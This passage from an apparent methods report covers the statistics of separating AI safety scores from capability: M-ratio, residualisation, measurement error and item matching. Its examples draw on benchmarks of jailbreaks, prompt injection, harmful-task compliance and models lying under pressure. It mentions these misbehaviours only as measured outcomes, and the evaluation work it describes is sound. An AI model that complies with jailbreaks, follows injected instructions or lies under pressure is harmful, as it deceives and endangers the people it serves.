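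The area under the curve has the largest overcorrection of the five ratios, probably because its value for useless confidence is 0.5 instead of 0. As an earlier section showed, an ideal observer's area is about 0.58 at 60% accuracy and 0.86 at 90%. Because of the same intercept problem, someone with random confidence would get a ratio of 0.5/0.58 = 0.86 when weak at the task and 0.5/0.86 = 0.58 when strong, despite having no insight in either case.

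Rahnev found no measure that clearly outperformed M-ratio. Three did about as well, including meta-noise, which estimates how much random noise affects a person's confidence. Another measure, meta-uncertainty, depended least on performance, with an effect size of 0.06. But it was also much noisier than the others, which may partly explain the small effect size, since noise makes any effect harder to detect.

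The corrected measures are less reliable. When the same 70 people took a test on different days, their M-ratios had a reliability of only 0.42 even with 400 answers per day, compared with 0.84 for *d*′. None of the corrected measures reached 0.5. The uncorrected ones did better, but perhaps only because they partly measured task performance, which is stable. Similarly, the regression correction in the first section removed real differences between models but left the noise in the residuals.

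Low performance makes this worse, as expected with a denominator near zero. In Guggenmos's simulations with 250 answers and 60% accuracy, M-ratios from two sessions had a correlation of 0.2. Even among real participants with at least 400 answers and a *d*′ above 0.5, 2.4% had a negative M-ratio and 4% had one above 1.5. Rahnev recommends tasks where *d*′ is above 1. Guggenmos tried several ways of handling the extreme values, with mixed results. Taking logarithms removed the linear trend with *d*′, but a more sophisticated statistical method made it steeper.

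A measure can still correlate with performance after a successful correction. Guggenmos notes that people who are better at a task may have more insight into their answers, or may have less because they put more effort into the task itself. In the first case, a perfect measure would still rise with performance, and removing the trend would remove a real difference in insight.

### M-ratio in language models

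In *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, Richard and Philippe Servajean gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 three tasks, each with two possible answers. The models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from it. After each answer, they rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Unlike people, language models can answer thousands of questions without getting tired. Each model judged 20,000 sentences in the first task and 10,000 in each of the others, so the estimates are far more precise than most of those for people.

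M-ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90, so none of the models used all the available information. The table shows DeepSeek's results on all three tasks and Mistral's on one, with M-diff calculated from the published values.

| | *d*′ | meta-*d*′ | Area under the type-2 curve | M-ratio | M-diff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, positive or negative | 3.24 | 2.25 | 0.80 | 0.69 | −0.99 |
| DeepSeek, speech or writing | 2.52 | 1.65 | 0.63 | 0.65 | −0.87 |
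| DeepSeek, missing word | 1.26 | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.71 | −0.37 |
| Mistral, speech or writing | 2.30 | 1.77 | 0.67 | 0.77 | −0.52 |

DeepSeek's area under the curve falls from 0.80 to 0.57 as the tasks get harder for it, while its M-ratio barely changes. Someone who looked only at the area would conclude that DeepSeek's metacognition is much better on the easiest task. Using M-diff would lead to the opposite conclusion, because it is closest to zero on the task DeepSeek is worst at.

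The correction can also reverse a comparison between models. DeepSeek on the first task has a larger area than Mistral on the second (0.80 against 0.67) but a smaller M-ratio (0.69 against 0.77). The Servajeans chose this pair, which differs in both model and task, to illustrate the point. When they compared models on the same task, the area and the M-ratio mostly agreed, largely because the models were about equally good at it. The correction should matter more when the models differ more in capability.

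These M-ratios may also be somewhat too high, because ordinary sentences surely vary in difficulty. Katyal and Fleming warn that mixing easy and hard items can raise M-ratio, as happens with staircase procedures, which adjust difficulty during the test.

### Questions without two fixed answers

M-ratio is hard to apply to questions with more than two possible answers, which include most of the questions people ask a chatbot. The history of *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, by the independent researcher Jon-Paul Cacioli, shows what can go wrong. The study used the probabilities that four small open models assigned to the words of their answers to measure how well the models' confidence tracked their accuracy on trivia questions.

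The first version of *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* used M-ratio. But a model answering an open question isn't choosing between two options, so there are no hits and false alarms for calculating *d*′. Cacioli had used right and wrong answers in place of the two options, so *d*′ and meta-*d*′ both came from the same table of confidence and correctness, which forced their ratio close to 1. The remaining variation mostly reflected whether confidence was more spread out for right answers or for wrong ones, not how efficiently the models used their information.

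Cacioli (2026), in *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*, used the same method before abandoning it, and the results show how unstable such a ratio can be. The study compared two versions of Llama 3 8B that differed only in how precisely they stored numbers. On the same arts questions, the M-ratio was the lowest of four subjects in the compressed version (0.61) and the highest in the full-precision version (1.54). The two versions' rankings of the subjects by M-ratio were unrelated, while their rankings by the area under the type-2 curve were identical.

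Cacioli attributes the change to dividing by *d*′, which was below 0.9 for every subject in both versions. That is probably part of the explanation, but meta-*d*′ for arts also rose, from 0.54 to 0.86. Compression can't be the whole cause either, because the compressed version's M-ratio for science went from 0.79, its lowest for any subject, on an earlier set of questions to 1.35, its highest, on the new ones. Because of the earlier result, Cacioli had already trained the model to judge its science answers better. The training brought no detectable improvement, and the weakness it targeted may have been only noise.

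The second version of *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* replaced M-ratio with a measure from information theory:

efficiency = information that confidence gives about correctness/uncertainty about correctness

Uncertainty here means entropy, measured in bits. The invented models W, Y and Z from the section on self-knowledge each answer correctly 60% of the time, which leaves 0.97 bits of uncertainty about whether an answer is right. W always states the same confidence, so it scores 0. Z's confidence separates right from wrong perfectly, so it scores 1. Y is right on 90% of one half of its answers and 30% of the other half. Someone who knows Y's confidence has an average of 0.68 bits of uncertainty left, so Y scores (0.97 − 0.68)/0.97, or about 0.30.

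This measure needs only confidence ratings and a record of which answers were right, so it works for any kind of question. Cacioli used it and found a perfect inverse relation between accuracy and efficiency across the four models, so the least accurate model had the most informative confidence ratings.

That result depended on the program that marked the answers. The program often rejected correct answers inside longer sentences, and some models were wordier than others. Cacioli compared the program's marks with human ones and found that it had rejected 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. The third version, from July 2026, corrected roughly half of this error. Mistral 7B's measured accuracy rose from 43% to 56%, and the model fell from first to third in efficiency.

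| | Accuracy on TriviaQA | Efficiency on TriviaQA | Efficiency on Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Base | 47.8% | 0.300 | 0.145 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 56.0% | 0.206 | 0.085 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 58.4% | 0.263 | 0.157 |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 62.7% | 0.151 | 0.108 |

The rank correlation between accuracy and efficiency is now −0.80 on TriviaQA and 0.00 on Natural Questions, a second set of questions, and Cacioli no longer claims an inverse relation. Four models are too few to provide much evidence for one, because a rank correlation of −0.80 or lower would occur one time in six even if accuracy and efficiency were unrelated. Even after the correction, about 18% of the answers that the program rejects are right.

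The information measure also doesn't control for capability the way M-ratio does. It divides by the uncertainty about whether an answer is right, whereas M-ratio divides by what an ideal observer could achieve with the same evidence. On a two-choice task with equally hard questions, an ideal observer would score about 0.02 at 60% accuracy and 0.26 at 90%, even though it uses its evidence perfectly in both cases. In Cacioli's data, the measure ranks the four models in the same order as the uncorrected area under the type-2 curve.

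Cacioli also looked at a practical use of confidence, keeping only the half of a model's answers with the highest confidence. This raised accuracy by 26 points for Llama 3 8B Base and 17 points for Gemma, and the gains followed the information measure exactly across the four models. Cacioli argues that differences in accuracy don't explain this result, because each gain compares a model with itself. But the gain is a difference with a ceiling. Gemma could have gained at most 37 points and Llama 3 8B Base at most 48, so they achieved 47% and 55% of what was possible. By that standard, Llama 3 8B Instruct does best, with 59%, and the results no longer follow the information measure exactly.

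## Does regressing out capability leave a measure of safety?

Ratios and differences assume a particular relation between a safety score and capability. Regression estimates that relation from a set of models, so it can handle a nonzero intercept or a slope other than 1. Residualisation then keeps each model's residual, which is its actual safety score minus the score the regression line predicts.

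The score equation from the first section shows what this leaves. If a score equals a constant plus *b* × capability, *c* × propensity and error, the residual is

*c* × (propensity − average propensity at that level of capability) + error

Regressing out capability removes its direct effect, *b*. It also removes any part of propensity that rises or falls with capability, which may or may not be a loss, depending on why the two are related. All of the error remains in the residual.

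Partial correlation applies the same idea to two scores. The tester regresses both on capability and correlates the residuals. If *X* and *Y* are the scores and *Z* is the capability index, the result is

partial correlation = (*r*<sub>XY</sub> − *r*<sub>XZ</sub>*r*<sub>YZ</sub>)/√((1 − *r*<sub>XZ</sub>²)(1 − *r*<sub>YZ</sub>²))

Suppose an honesty score and a refusal score correlate at 0.6 with each other and each correlates at 0.7 with capability. Their partial correlation, controlling for capability, is (0.6 − 0.49)/(1 − 0.49), or 0.22, so most of their correlation seems to come from capability.

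### Effective robustness

Researchers who study image classifiers have used residuals this way for years. Classifiers usually do worse on photos that differ from their training photos, and many techniques are supposed to fix this. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested whether these techniques work, using 204 classifiers built for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photos.

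They give the example of one classifier that scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on a shifted one, and another that scores 90% and 76%. The second does slightly better on the shifted photos, but only because it is better at classifying photos in general. To separate the two, Taori and colleagues defined

effective robustness = accuracy on the shifted test − accuracy predicted from the standard test

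They fitted the prediction line only to 78 standard classifiers, which had no special robustness technique. Testers who residualise safety scores usually fit the line to every model in the panel. The residuals then average zero, so they can't show that models in general have become safer. A line fitted only to untreated models can show this, because all the treated models could lie above it. The obvious untreated group for safety would be models without safety training, but these are often base models, which differ from chat models in other ways too.

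The method worked well for classifiers because the line fitted closely. Accuracy on the original ImageNet test explained almost all the variation between standard classifiers on a repeat of the test with new photos. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and found similar lines for several other kinds of shift, often with over 98% of the variance explained. With so little scatter, even a small residual is noticeable. Most robustness techniques did not lift classifiers above the line on natural photos. The main exception was training on much more data, and its benefits were small and inconsistent.

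A positive residual isn't enough to show that a technique is useful. Classifiers trained to resist adversarial examples (images altered to fool them) were on average 6.7 points above the line on a test using video frames. But the ResNet-50 classifiers trained this way scored 8.5 points lower on that test than a ResNet-50 without the training. The training had lowered their standard accuracy, which lowered the accuracy the line predicted for them on the video frames. Taori and colleagues therefore require a technique to improve both the residual and the accuracy on the shifted test. They call the gain in accuracy on the shifted test relative robustness.

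The same thing could happen with a safety technique. In the first section's table of five invented models, T scored 80 on capability and 73 on safety, one point above the line. Suppose a new technique lowers T's capability score to 60 and its safety score to 65. At that capability, the line predicts a safety score of 60, so T's residual rises from +1 to +5 even though T refuses fewer harmful prompts.

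Effective robustness also depends on which standard test the prediction uses. In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) compared classifiers trained on ImageNet with others trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photos. The YFCC models looked more robust when the researchers controlled for accuracy on ImageNet, but the result reversed when they controlled for accuracy on a test made from YFCC. Models do worse on a standard test that doesn't match their training data, so the line predicts too low an accuracy for them on the shifted test and their residuals come out too high.

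Shi and colleagues then controlled for two standard tests at once, one matched to each kind of training data. This reduced the apparent average effective robustness of models trained on LAION, another collection of captioned images, from 5.96 points to 0.00. On a test made of paintings, sculptures and other renditions, the regression explained 98% of the variance, up from 22%.

An MMLU correction could similarly benefit a developer whose models score lower on MMLU than their general ability would suggest, at least on safety tests where scores rise with capability. Controlling for several capability tests should reduce this advantage. But the exact method of Shi and colleagues requires a test matched to each model's training data, and most AI developers keep that data private.

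### Capability that the index misses

Even a suitable index removes only the part of capability that it measures. Suppose three tests measure capability and nothing else, each with a reliability of 0.8. A tester uses one of them as the capability index and mistakenly calls the other two "honesty" and "refusal". Every pair correlates at √(0.8 × 0.8), or 0.8. The partial correlation between "honesty" and "refusal" is then

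(0.8 − 0.8 × 0.8)/(1 − 0.8 × 0.8) = 0.16/0.36 = 0.44

Because the capability index is noisy, the regression removes too little of the capability that the honesty and refusal scores share. The tester would conclude that the two scores share something beyond capability, even though both reflect only capability.

*Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) illustrates this with simulated data on ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools. Both rise on hot days, and over 120 days they correlated at 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced this to −0.02. Controlling instead for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.4, left a partial correlation of 0.33. In 10,000 repeats of the simulation, ice cream sales appeared to predict deaths "over and above" the heat ratings 92% of the time.

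Larger samples make this mistake more likely, because they make it easier to detect the correlation that the noisy control leaves behind. In the example with three tests, the result would be statistically significant about half the time with 20 models and almost always with 100.

Language models can answer a great many questions, so random error in the index may not be the main problem. Wang and colleagues estimated the reliability of their MMLU scores at 0.96 and of their GPQA scores at 0.97. A bigger worry is that these tests measure knowledge, while many agent-safety tests also depend on skill with tools. The algebra is the same as for random error. Suppose two agent-safety scores each correlate at 0.9 with tool skill and have nothing else in common, while the knowledge index correlates at 0.7 with tool skill. The two scores then correlate at 0.81 with each other and at 0.63 with the index.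 Controlling for the index leaves a partial correlation of 0.68 between them.

*Misstatements, misperceptions, and mistakes in controlling for covariates in observational research* warns that researchers may write that they controlled for something when they didn't. A researcher who adjusts for MMLU scores has controlled for those scores, but needs a further argument to show that this amounts to controlling for capability.

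### Noise in the residuals

Suppose now that the index is perfect and only the safety score contains random error. If the score has a variance of 1 and correlates with capability at *r*, regression removes *r*² of the variance. All of this comes from real differences between models, because capability can't predict random error. So

reliability of the residual = (reliability of the score − *r*²)/(1 − *r*²)

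| Correlation with capability | Residual reliability if the score's is 0.80 | Residual reliability if the score's is 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| 0.85 | 0.28 | 0.82 |

The scores that most need correcting therefore have the least reliable residuals. At a reliability of 0.28, 72% of the variance in the residuals is noise, so a ranking based on them would change a lot if the tester used different prompts.

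Noise also makes real relations harder to detect. If two sets of residuals both have a reliability of 0.28 and their errors are independent, their expected correlation is at most 0.28, even if they reflect exactly the same trait. If a tester finds no correlation between two safety scores after adjusting for capability, the reason may be that the adjustment removed most of what the tests could measure.

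Lengthening the test is a good way to make the residual more reliable. By the Spearman–Brown formula, which predicts how reliability grows with test length, raising a score's reliability from 0.80 to 0.95 takes 4.75 times as many prompts of the same kind. For a score that correlates at 0.85 with capability, this would raise the residual's reliability from 0.28 to about 0.65. That is below the 0.82 in the table because removing noise from the score also raises its correlation with capability, to about 0.93.

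### Curves and ceilings

A straight-line fit is also misleading when the relation between capability and safety is curved. Suppose five models have capability scores of 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80 and safety scores of 50, 70, 85, 93 and 97. The scores lie on a smooth curve that flattens near 100, so no model is unusually safe for its capability. But the best-fitting straight line leaves residuals of about −6, +3, +6, +2 and −5. The middle model therefore looks safest for its capability, and the line predicts an impossible safety score of 102 for the strongest model.

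The studies of image classifiers avoid this by changing the scale. The logit of a proportion *p* is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which stretches out differences near 0 and 1. Going from 50% to 73% is one unit on this scale, and so is going from 73% to 88%. Shi and colleagues fit the line

logit(predicted accuracy) = *w* × logit(standard accuracy) + constant

and convert the prediction back to a percentage before subtracting it. Miller and colleagues use a similar transformation, the probit, and report that either makes the lines much more precise. In the example above, taking the logit of the safety scores alone is enough to put the five models almost exactly on a line.

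No transformation of the safety scores can separate models that are at the ceiling. Wang and colleagues first measured jailbreak safety with a single role-play prompt, and 11 of the 22 models refused every request. Those 11 models have the same safety score, so their residuals differ only because their capability scores do. When they averaged results over three jailbreaks, no model was at the ceiling.

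The way testers choose items can also make the relation between capability and test score nonlinear. ImageNet-A consists of photos that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that classifiers weaker than ResNet-50 performed close to chance on it. Above that level, each extra point on ImageNet came with at least eight on ImageNet-A, so they had to fit separate lines for the weaker and stronger classifiers. A safety test built from prompts that jailbroke one particular model might show a similar change in slope near that model's capability level.

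Sometimes there isn't a useful line. When Miller and colleagues trained classifiers to find tumours in tissue samples, those with 95% accuracy on samples from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% on samples from a new one. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data and irrelevant features can even make accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data negatively correlated. A tester therefore needs to plot safety scores against capability before trusting the residuals, and shouldn't assume that a line found for one test will hold for another.

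### The panel and its developers

A model's residual depends on the other models in the panel. Among the five invented models in the first section, R had the best residual, +5, and T had +1. If the tester drops the two weakest models and refits the line to the other three, R and T tie at +2, although neither model has changed. A residual is therefore only meaningful with a list of the models used to fit the line, and testers can't directly compare residuals from different panels.

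Models from the same developer make this worse because they tend to have similar residuals. Wang and colleagues adjusted models' safety ranks for capability, using seven developers with at least three models each. After a correction for the number of groups, differences between developers accounted for roughly a third of the remaining variation in misalignment safety and over half in jailbreak safety.

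These differences may well be real, since developers train their models differently. But if one company's models happen to refuse often and also do well on another test, each additional model from that company will seem to confirm that the two are correlated.

One way to allow for this is to resample whole developers instead of single models. The analyst draws developers at random from the original list, allowing repeats, and recalculates the correlation using all the models from the developers drawn. Repeating this many times shows how much the correlation varies with which developers are in the panel.

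### Using residuals in a second analysis

Researchers often want to know what explains the residuals, for example whether a new kind of honesty training raises honesty beyond what capability predicts. Regressing honesty on capability and then comparing the residuals of trained and untrained models gives the wrong answer if training and capability are correlated.

Suppose four weak models would each score 30 for honesty without the training, and four strong ones would each score 50. The training adds 10 points. One of the weak models and three of the strong ones have had it.

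| | Honesty | Predicted from capability | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, trained (1 model) | 40 | 32.5 | +7.5 |
| Weak, untrained (3 models) | 30 | 32.5 | −2.5 |
| Strong, trained (3 models) | 60 | 57.5 | +2.5 |
| Strong, untrained (1 model) | 50 | 57.5 | −7.5 |

The trained models have an average residual of +3.75 and the untrained ones −3.75, so the training appears to add 7.5 points instead of 10. The capability coefficient in the first regression includes part of the training's effect, because the strong models were more likely to have had the training. In general, this procedure multiplies the true effect by 1 − *r*², where *r* is the correlation between training and capability (0.5 here).

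A single regression with both capability and training as predictors gives the correct 10 points. Freckleton (2002) makes this argument in *On the Misuse of Residuals in Ecology* to ecologists, who often use residuals to control for unwanted effects. A 2001 paper with the same main title found that 8% of the papers in the *Journal of Animal Ecology* in 1999 analysed residuals in a similar way. The mistake is also common in accounting research, where Chen, Hribar and Melessa (2018) showed in *Incorrect Inferences When Using Residuals as Dependent Variables* that it can produce false positives and false negatives.

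Residualising a predictor causes a different problem. Suppose a researcher uses refusal and capability to predict how often models cause incidents. Because the two are correlated, the researcher replaces refusal with its residual after regressing it on capability. Wurm and Fisicaro (2014), in *What residualizing predictors in regression analyses does*, point out that this doesn't change the result for the residualised variable. Ordinary regression already estimates refusal's coefficient using only the part of refusal that capability can't explain.

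The result for the other variable does change, and for the worse. Wurm and Fisicaro used data on sentence reading times. The number of new concepts in a sentence had no significant effect once the number of words was in the regression. When they replaced the number of words with its residual, each new concept seemed to add 1.5 seconds, the same estimate as in a regression without sentence length. The standard error was smaller than in either of the other two regressions, so the effect looked more certain than it was. In the safety example, the regression would attribute everything capability and refusal share to capability.

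Wurm and Fisicaro also object to treating a residualised variable as a purified version of the original. Their residual for the number of words is a set of prediction errors, so calling it sentence length would be misleading. "Capability-adjusted honesty" is similarly misleading if readers take it to mean honesty with capability removed. The adjusted score may also reflect tool skill, ability to recognise tests, quirks of the grader and noise.

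### Adjusted results for AI agents

Wang and colleagues provide a good test of how much residuals can show in practice. They checked whether each of three agent-safety scores predicted three other outcomes after adjusting for their capability composite of MMLU and GPQA. They converted all the measures to ranks to reduce the influence of curved relationships and extreme scores, then regressed the safety and outcome ranks on the capability ranks and computed the Spearman correlation between the residuals.

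| Safety score | Task success | Misalignment safety | Jailbreak safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Judge (harmless records judged safe) | −0.09 | +0.37 | −0.11 |
| InjecAgent (resisting hidden instructions) | +0.16 | +0.28 | +0.21 |
| AgentHarm (harmful tasks not completed) | −0.23 | +0.13 | +0.72 |

Only the correlation between AgentHarm and jailbreak safety is statistically significant. It comes from 19 models, and shuffling the residuals gave a correlation at least this strong in about one of every 2,000 shuffles. The usual formula gives a 95% interval from 0.38 to 0.89. But the 19 models come from only eight developers, and resampling whole developers gives a wider interval, from 0.17 to 0.97.

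Capability that the index missed probably doesn't explain this correlation. The index correlates at only 0.08 with jailbreak safety, and AgentHarm safety correlates at about 0.12 with the GPQA scores published for 18 of the models. Because these correlations are so weak, adjusting for capability can hardly have changed the result, and the raw correlation must also have been about 0.7. An unmeasured ability could explain it only if that ability strongly affected both safety scores and was almost unrelated to knowledge.

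A more likely explanation is that the tests overlap. Both measure whether a model goes along with harmful requests, so their scores should correlate if the tests work. Wang and colleagues therefore treat the result as convergent evidence about harmful compliance rather than general safety. Failed attempts at harmful tasks don't seem to explain the correlation, because it was still +0.67 when the researchers replaced AgentHarm's usual score with a refusal rate judged by a different model.

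Missing data are a more serious weakness. Two models had no valid AgentHarm score, and they might have been exceptions to the pattern. Wang and colleagues tried every possible combination of scores for the two, and the correlation stayed between +0.46 and +0.78. But if both models had scored 0.90 for safety, the interval from resampling developers would have run from −0.22 to +0.90.

The other eight correlations are weak evidence that the scores are unrelated, because the study had only 18 models. It had an 80% chance of detecting a true partial correlation of about 0.62, but only about a 35% chance of detecting one of 0.4. Detecting a correlation of 0.4 with 80% probability would take roughly 48 independent models. The interval for AgentHarm and task success runs from −0.79 to +0.23, so models that avoid harmful tasks might be much worse at ordinary ones, or slightly better.

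Here too, the result depends on the scoring rule. Among the 18 models with every score, the adjusted correlation between R-Judge and misalignment safety is +0.41 when R-Judge is scored on harmless records and −0.46 when it is scored on unsafe ones. Neither correlation is statistically significant. The misalignment score has a reliability of 0.70, the lowest of the outcomes that Wang and colleagues could check, which makes any real relation harder to detect.

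### Correcting for measurement error

A tester who knows the reliability of the capability index can correct the partial correlation by dividing each score's correlation with the index by the square root of that reliability before using the formula. For the three tests that measured only capability, this changes each correlation with the index from 0.8 to 0.8/√0.8, or 0.894. The numerator becomes 0.8 − 0.894², which is zero, so the false relation between "honesty" and "refusal" disappears.

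The corrected correlation depends heavily on the assumed reliability, though. If the tester assumes a reliability of 0.9 when it is really 0.8, the corrected correlation is 0.31. If the tester assumes 0.7, it is −1.33, which is impossible because a correlation can't be below −1. Westfall and Yarkoni therefore recommend trying a range of reliabilities to see whether the conclusion still holds.

At the start of this section, honesty and refusal had a partial correlation of 0.22. If the index has a reliability of 0.8, the corrected value is about −0.03, so an imperfect index could easily explain that result. But the correlation between AgentHarm and jailbreak safety would still be about 0.71 even if the index's reliability were only 0.4.

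A latent-variable model can estimate the reliability instead of assuming it. The model uses several capability tests and treats capability as an unobserved variable that explains why their scores correlate. Whatever is peculiar to one test counts as error. Westfall and Yarkoni tried this on data from 604 people who had taken two personality questionnaires that both measured traits such as extraversion. The two extraversion scores often seemed to make separate contributions to predicting people's behaviour in ordinary regressions, as if they measured different traits, but almost never did in the latent-variable models.

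But the correction needs far more data. Westfall and Yarkoni used simulations to estimate the sample sizes needed for an 80% chance of detecting a real relation when the confound is strongly related to both variables.

| True partial correlation | Control measured perfectly | Reliability 0.8 | Reliability 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 80 | 180 | 1,200 |
| 0.2 | 200 | 400 | 2,300 |
| 0.1 | 800 | 1,600 | Tens of thousands |

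If the confound is only weakly related to the other variables, a reliability of 0.8 makes almost no difference, and even a reliability of 0.4 raises the figure in the first row only from about 80 to 110. The correction also matters least in this case.

No safety study described so far has nearly as many models as the harder cases require. Even the 179 models that Ho and colleagues used for their capability scale would barely be enough to detect a partial correlation of 0.3 with a reliability of 0.8, and many of those models come from the same few developers. Adding questions is much easier than adding models, and a longer capability test would move a study towards the first column of the table, where 80 models can be enough instead of 180.

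More questions help only if they measure the right ability. A latent variable built from MMLU, GPQA and other knowledge tests measures knowledge more precisely, but regressing it out still leaves tool skill in the residuals.

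## Can models be compared at matched difficulty or matched ability?

Regression adjusts for capability after testing, and it needs more models than most safety studies have. A tester can instead choose test items, models or conditions with the same baseline performance, so that capability is equal from the start. This can work with two models, or even one, but each kind of matching can fail in a different way.

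### The most discriminating test shows the largest gap

Much of the theory comes from research on schizophrenia. People with schizophrenia tend to do worse than others on almost every mental task, so psychologists looked for tasks on which they did especially badly, hoping to learn what the illness damages. Chapman and Chapman (1984), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, explained why this method often misleads. A group that is somewhat worse at everything falls furthest behind on the test with the most reliable and most spread-out scores, usually one with items of medium difficulty. Researchers can then mistake a property of the test for a special weakness in the patients. In their original 1973 article, Chapman and Chapman argued that such artifacts made most studies of this kind hard to interpret.

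Item response theory, which models the answers to individual test items, shows how large the effect can be. Its common two-parameter version is the equation that Ho and colleagues use for whole benchmarks:

chance of passing an item = σ(*a* × (θ − *b*))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, *b* is the item's difficulty, and *a* is the item's discrimination, or the steepness of the curve. The table shows the equation's results for two test-takers with abilities of 1 and 0.

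| Item | Ability 1 | Ability 0 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty 0.5, discrimination 2 | 73% | 27% | 46 points |
| Difficulty 0.5, discrimination 0.5 | 56% | 44% | 12 points |
| Difficulty 3, discrimination 2 | 1.8% | 0.2% | 1.6 points |

The same thing can happen with AI models. Suppose the first row describes a set of harmful tasks and the second a set of harmless ones, and neither model ever refuses. The stronger model completes 73% of the harmful tasks and 56% of the harmless ones, while the weaker model completes 27% and 44%. The stronger model seems more inclined toward harmful tasks, although both models are equally willing to do them. If the harmless tasks were the more discriminating ones, the weaker model would seem more inclined toward harmful tasks.

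Baron and Treiman warn of this problem in any comparison of groups on an experimental task and a control task (*Some problems in the study of differences in cognitive processes*, 1980). AgentHarm's pairs of harmful and harmless tasks have the same structure. Giving both versions the same tools and steps should help, but a tester has to run them to find out whether they discriminate between models equally well.

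### Choosing comparable items

Chapman and Chapman's remedy was to match tests on reliability and on the distributions of scores and item difficulty, calibrating them only on healthy people. A safety tester could similarly calibrate harmful and harmless tasks only on models that rarely refuse, because cautious models' refusals would make the harmful tasks look difficult.

Matching is hard to verify with few test-takers. *The complex interaction between anxiety and cognition* measured discriminating power the Chapmans' way, by multiplying the variance of the scores by their reliability. It got 33 for a verbal memory test and 49 for a spatial one, and treated the tests as equally sensitive because the difference wasn't statistically significant among 24 people. But the square roots of these variances differ by a factor of about 1.2, so if the estimates are right, a general deficit would produce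 a gap about a fifth larger on the spatial test than on the verbal one. A safety tester with two dozen models would face the same uncertainty.

Another option is to make the items so easy that capability hardly matters. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues did this to measure propensities such as risk aversion. Each of their questions has one option that a model biased in one direction would tend to pick, one that a model with the opposite bias would tend to pick, and a third that is irrelevant or clearly inferior. A model that often picks the third is probably answering at random. This method works for simple preferences, but nobody can make a complicated deception easy without changing what the test measures.

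A tester can also score each model only on the items it can do, as MASK does when it drops propositions about which a model has no stable belief. The models are then scored on different questions, which may include some they got right only by guessing. Suppose a tester asks 100 four-option questions neutrally, keeps the ones a model gets right, and asks those again under pressure to lie. Neither model in the table ever lies, but both guess when they don't know the answer, and they make a new guess each time.

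| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Answers it knows | 50 | 90 |
| Right when neutral, including lucky guesses | 62.5 | 92.5 |
| Of those, wrong under pressure | 9.4 | 1.9 |
| Apparent rate of lying | 15% | 2% |

This is regression to the mean. Results selected for being good are partly due to luck, so they tend to be worse the next time. To correct for this, researchers can ask the selected questions neutrally a second time and compare the answers under pressure with those new answers. Asking each question several times before keeping it, as MASK does, also removes most of the lucky guesses.

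Selecting items for their discrimination has the same weakness. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted the two-parameter equation to eight safety benchmarks and up to 192 models. They split the models in half, picked the 25 most discriminating items using one half, and measured those items' discrimination again in the other. The items kept only 28% of their apparent discrimination on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench, both tests of refusing harmful requests. Fitting methods that pull extreme estimates towards typical values raised these figures to 68% and 76%. Testers who match items on estimates from a few dozen models should therefore expect much of the match to disappear with new models.

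### Adjusting the difficulty for each test-taker

Experiments on perception often use a staircase, which makes the task harder after two right answers in a row and easier after each wrong one. The difficulty settles where the chance of two right answers in a row, *p*², is 0.5, so the chance of one right answer, *p*, is about 0.71. Because all participants end up roughly 71% accurate, researchers can compare how well people's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones without first correcting for performance.

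A staircase mixes easy and hard trials, which makes confidence look more informative. *How experimental procedures influence estimates of metacognitive ability* (Rahnev and Fleming, 2019) gives an extreme example in which half the images are invisible and half are obvious, so accuracy is 75%. Anyone can report low confidence on the invisible images and high confidence on the obvious ones, and doing so would give an area under the type-2 ROC curve of 0.83. If every image were equally hard and accuracy were still 75%, even an ideal observer would get only about 0.71.

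The effect is smaller in real staircases but still matters. Rahnev and Fleming reanalysed data from 31 people, comparing each person's trials at their most common difficulty with all of their trials. Task performance was about the same in both sets, but M-ratio was 0.18 higher when they used all the trials. That is more than twice the difference in M-ratio between DeepSeek and Mistral in the earlier comparison. The inflation was also larger for people whose trials varied more in difficulty, so it can distort comparisons between people as well as raise everyone's score. In perception experiments, researchers can avoid the problem by fixing the contrast to keep difficulty at a single level, but trivia questions have no equivalent setting.

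For language models, the closest thing to a staircase is adaptive testing. After each answer, the program re-estimates the model's ability and picks the item expected to give the most information about it. An item's information is *a*²*P*(1 − *P*), where *a* is the item's discrimination and *P* is the model's chance of passing it. At equal discrimination, an item the model passes half the time is about 13 times as informative as one it passes 98% of the time. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that ten items chosen this way estimated scores on three of their benchmarks with 18% to 34% less error than ten random items.

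This saves a lot of money, but different models then take different tests. The equation puts their results on one scale only if all the items measure the same trait. If one model gets mostly requests about chemical weapons and another gets mostly requests for copyrighted text, a difference between their results may come from the subject of the requests.

Adaptive testing doesn't control for capability either, because "ability" in these studies means whatever makes the safe response more likely. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) fitted the same equation to six benchmarks. One was the biology part of WMDP, where a high "safety ability" mostly means knowing little biology.

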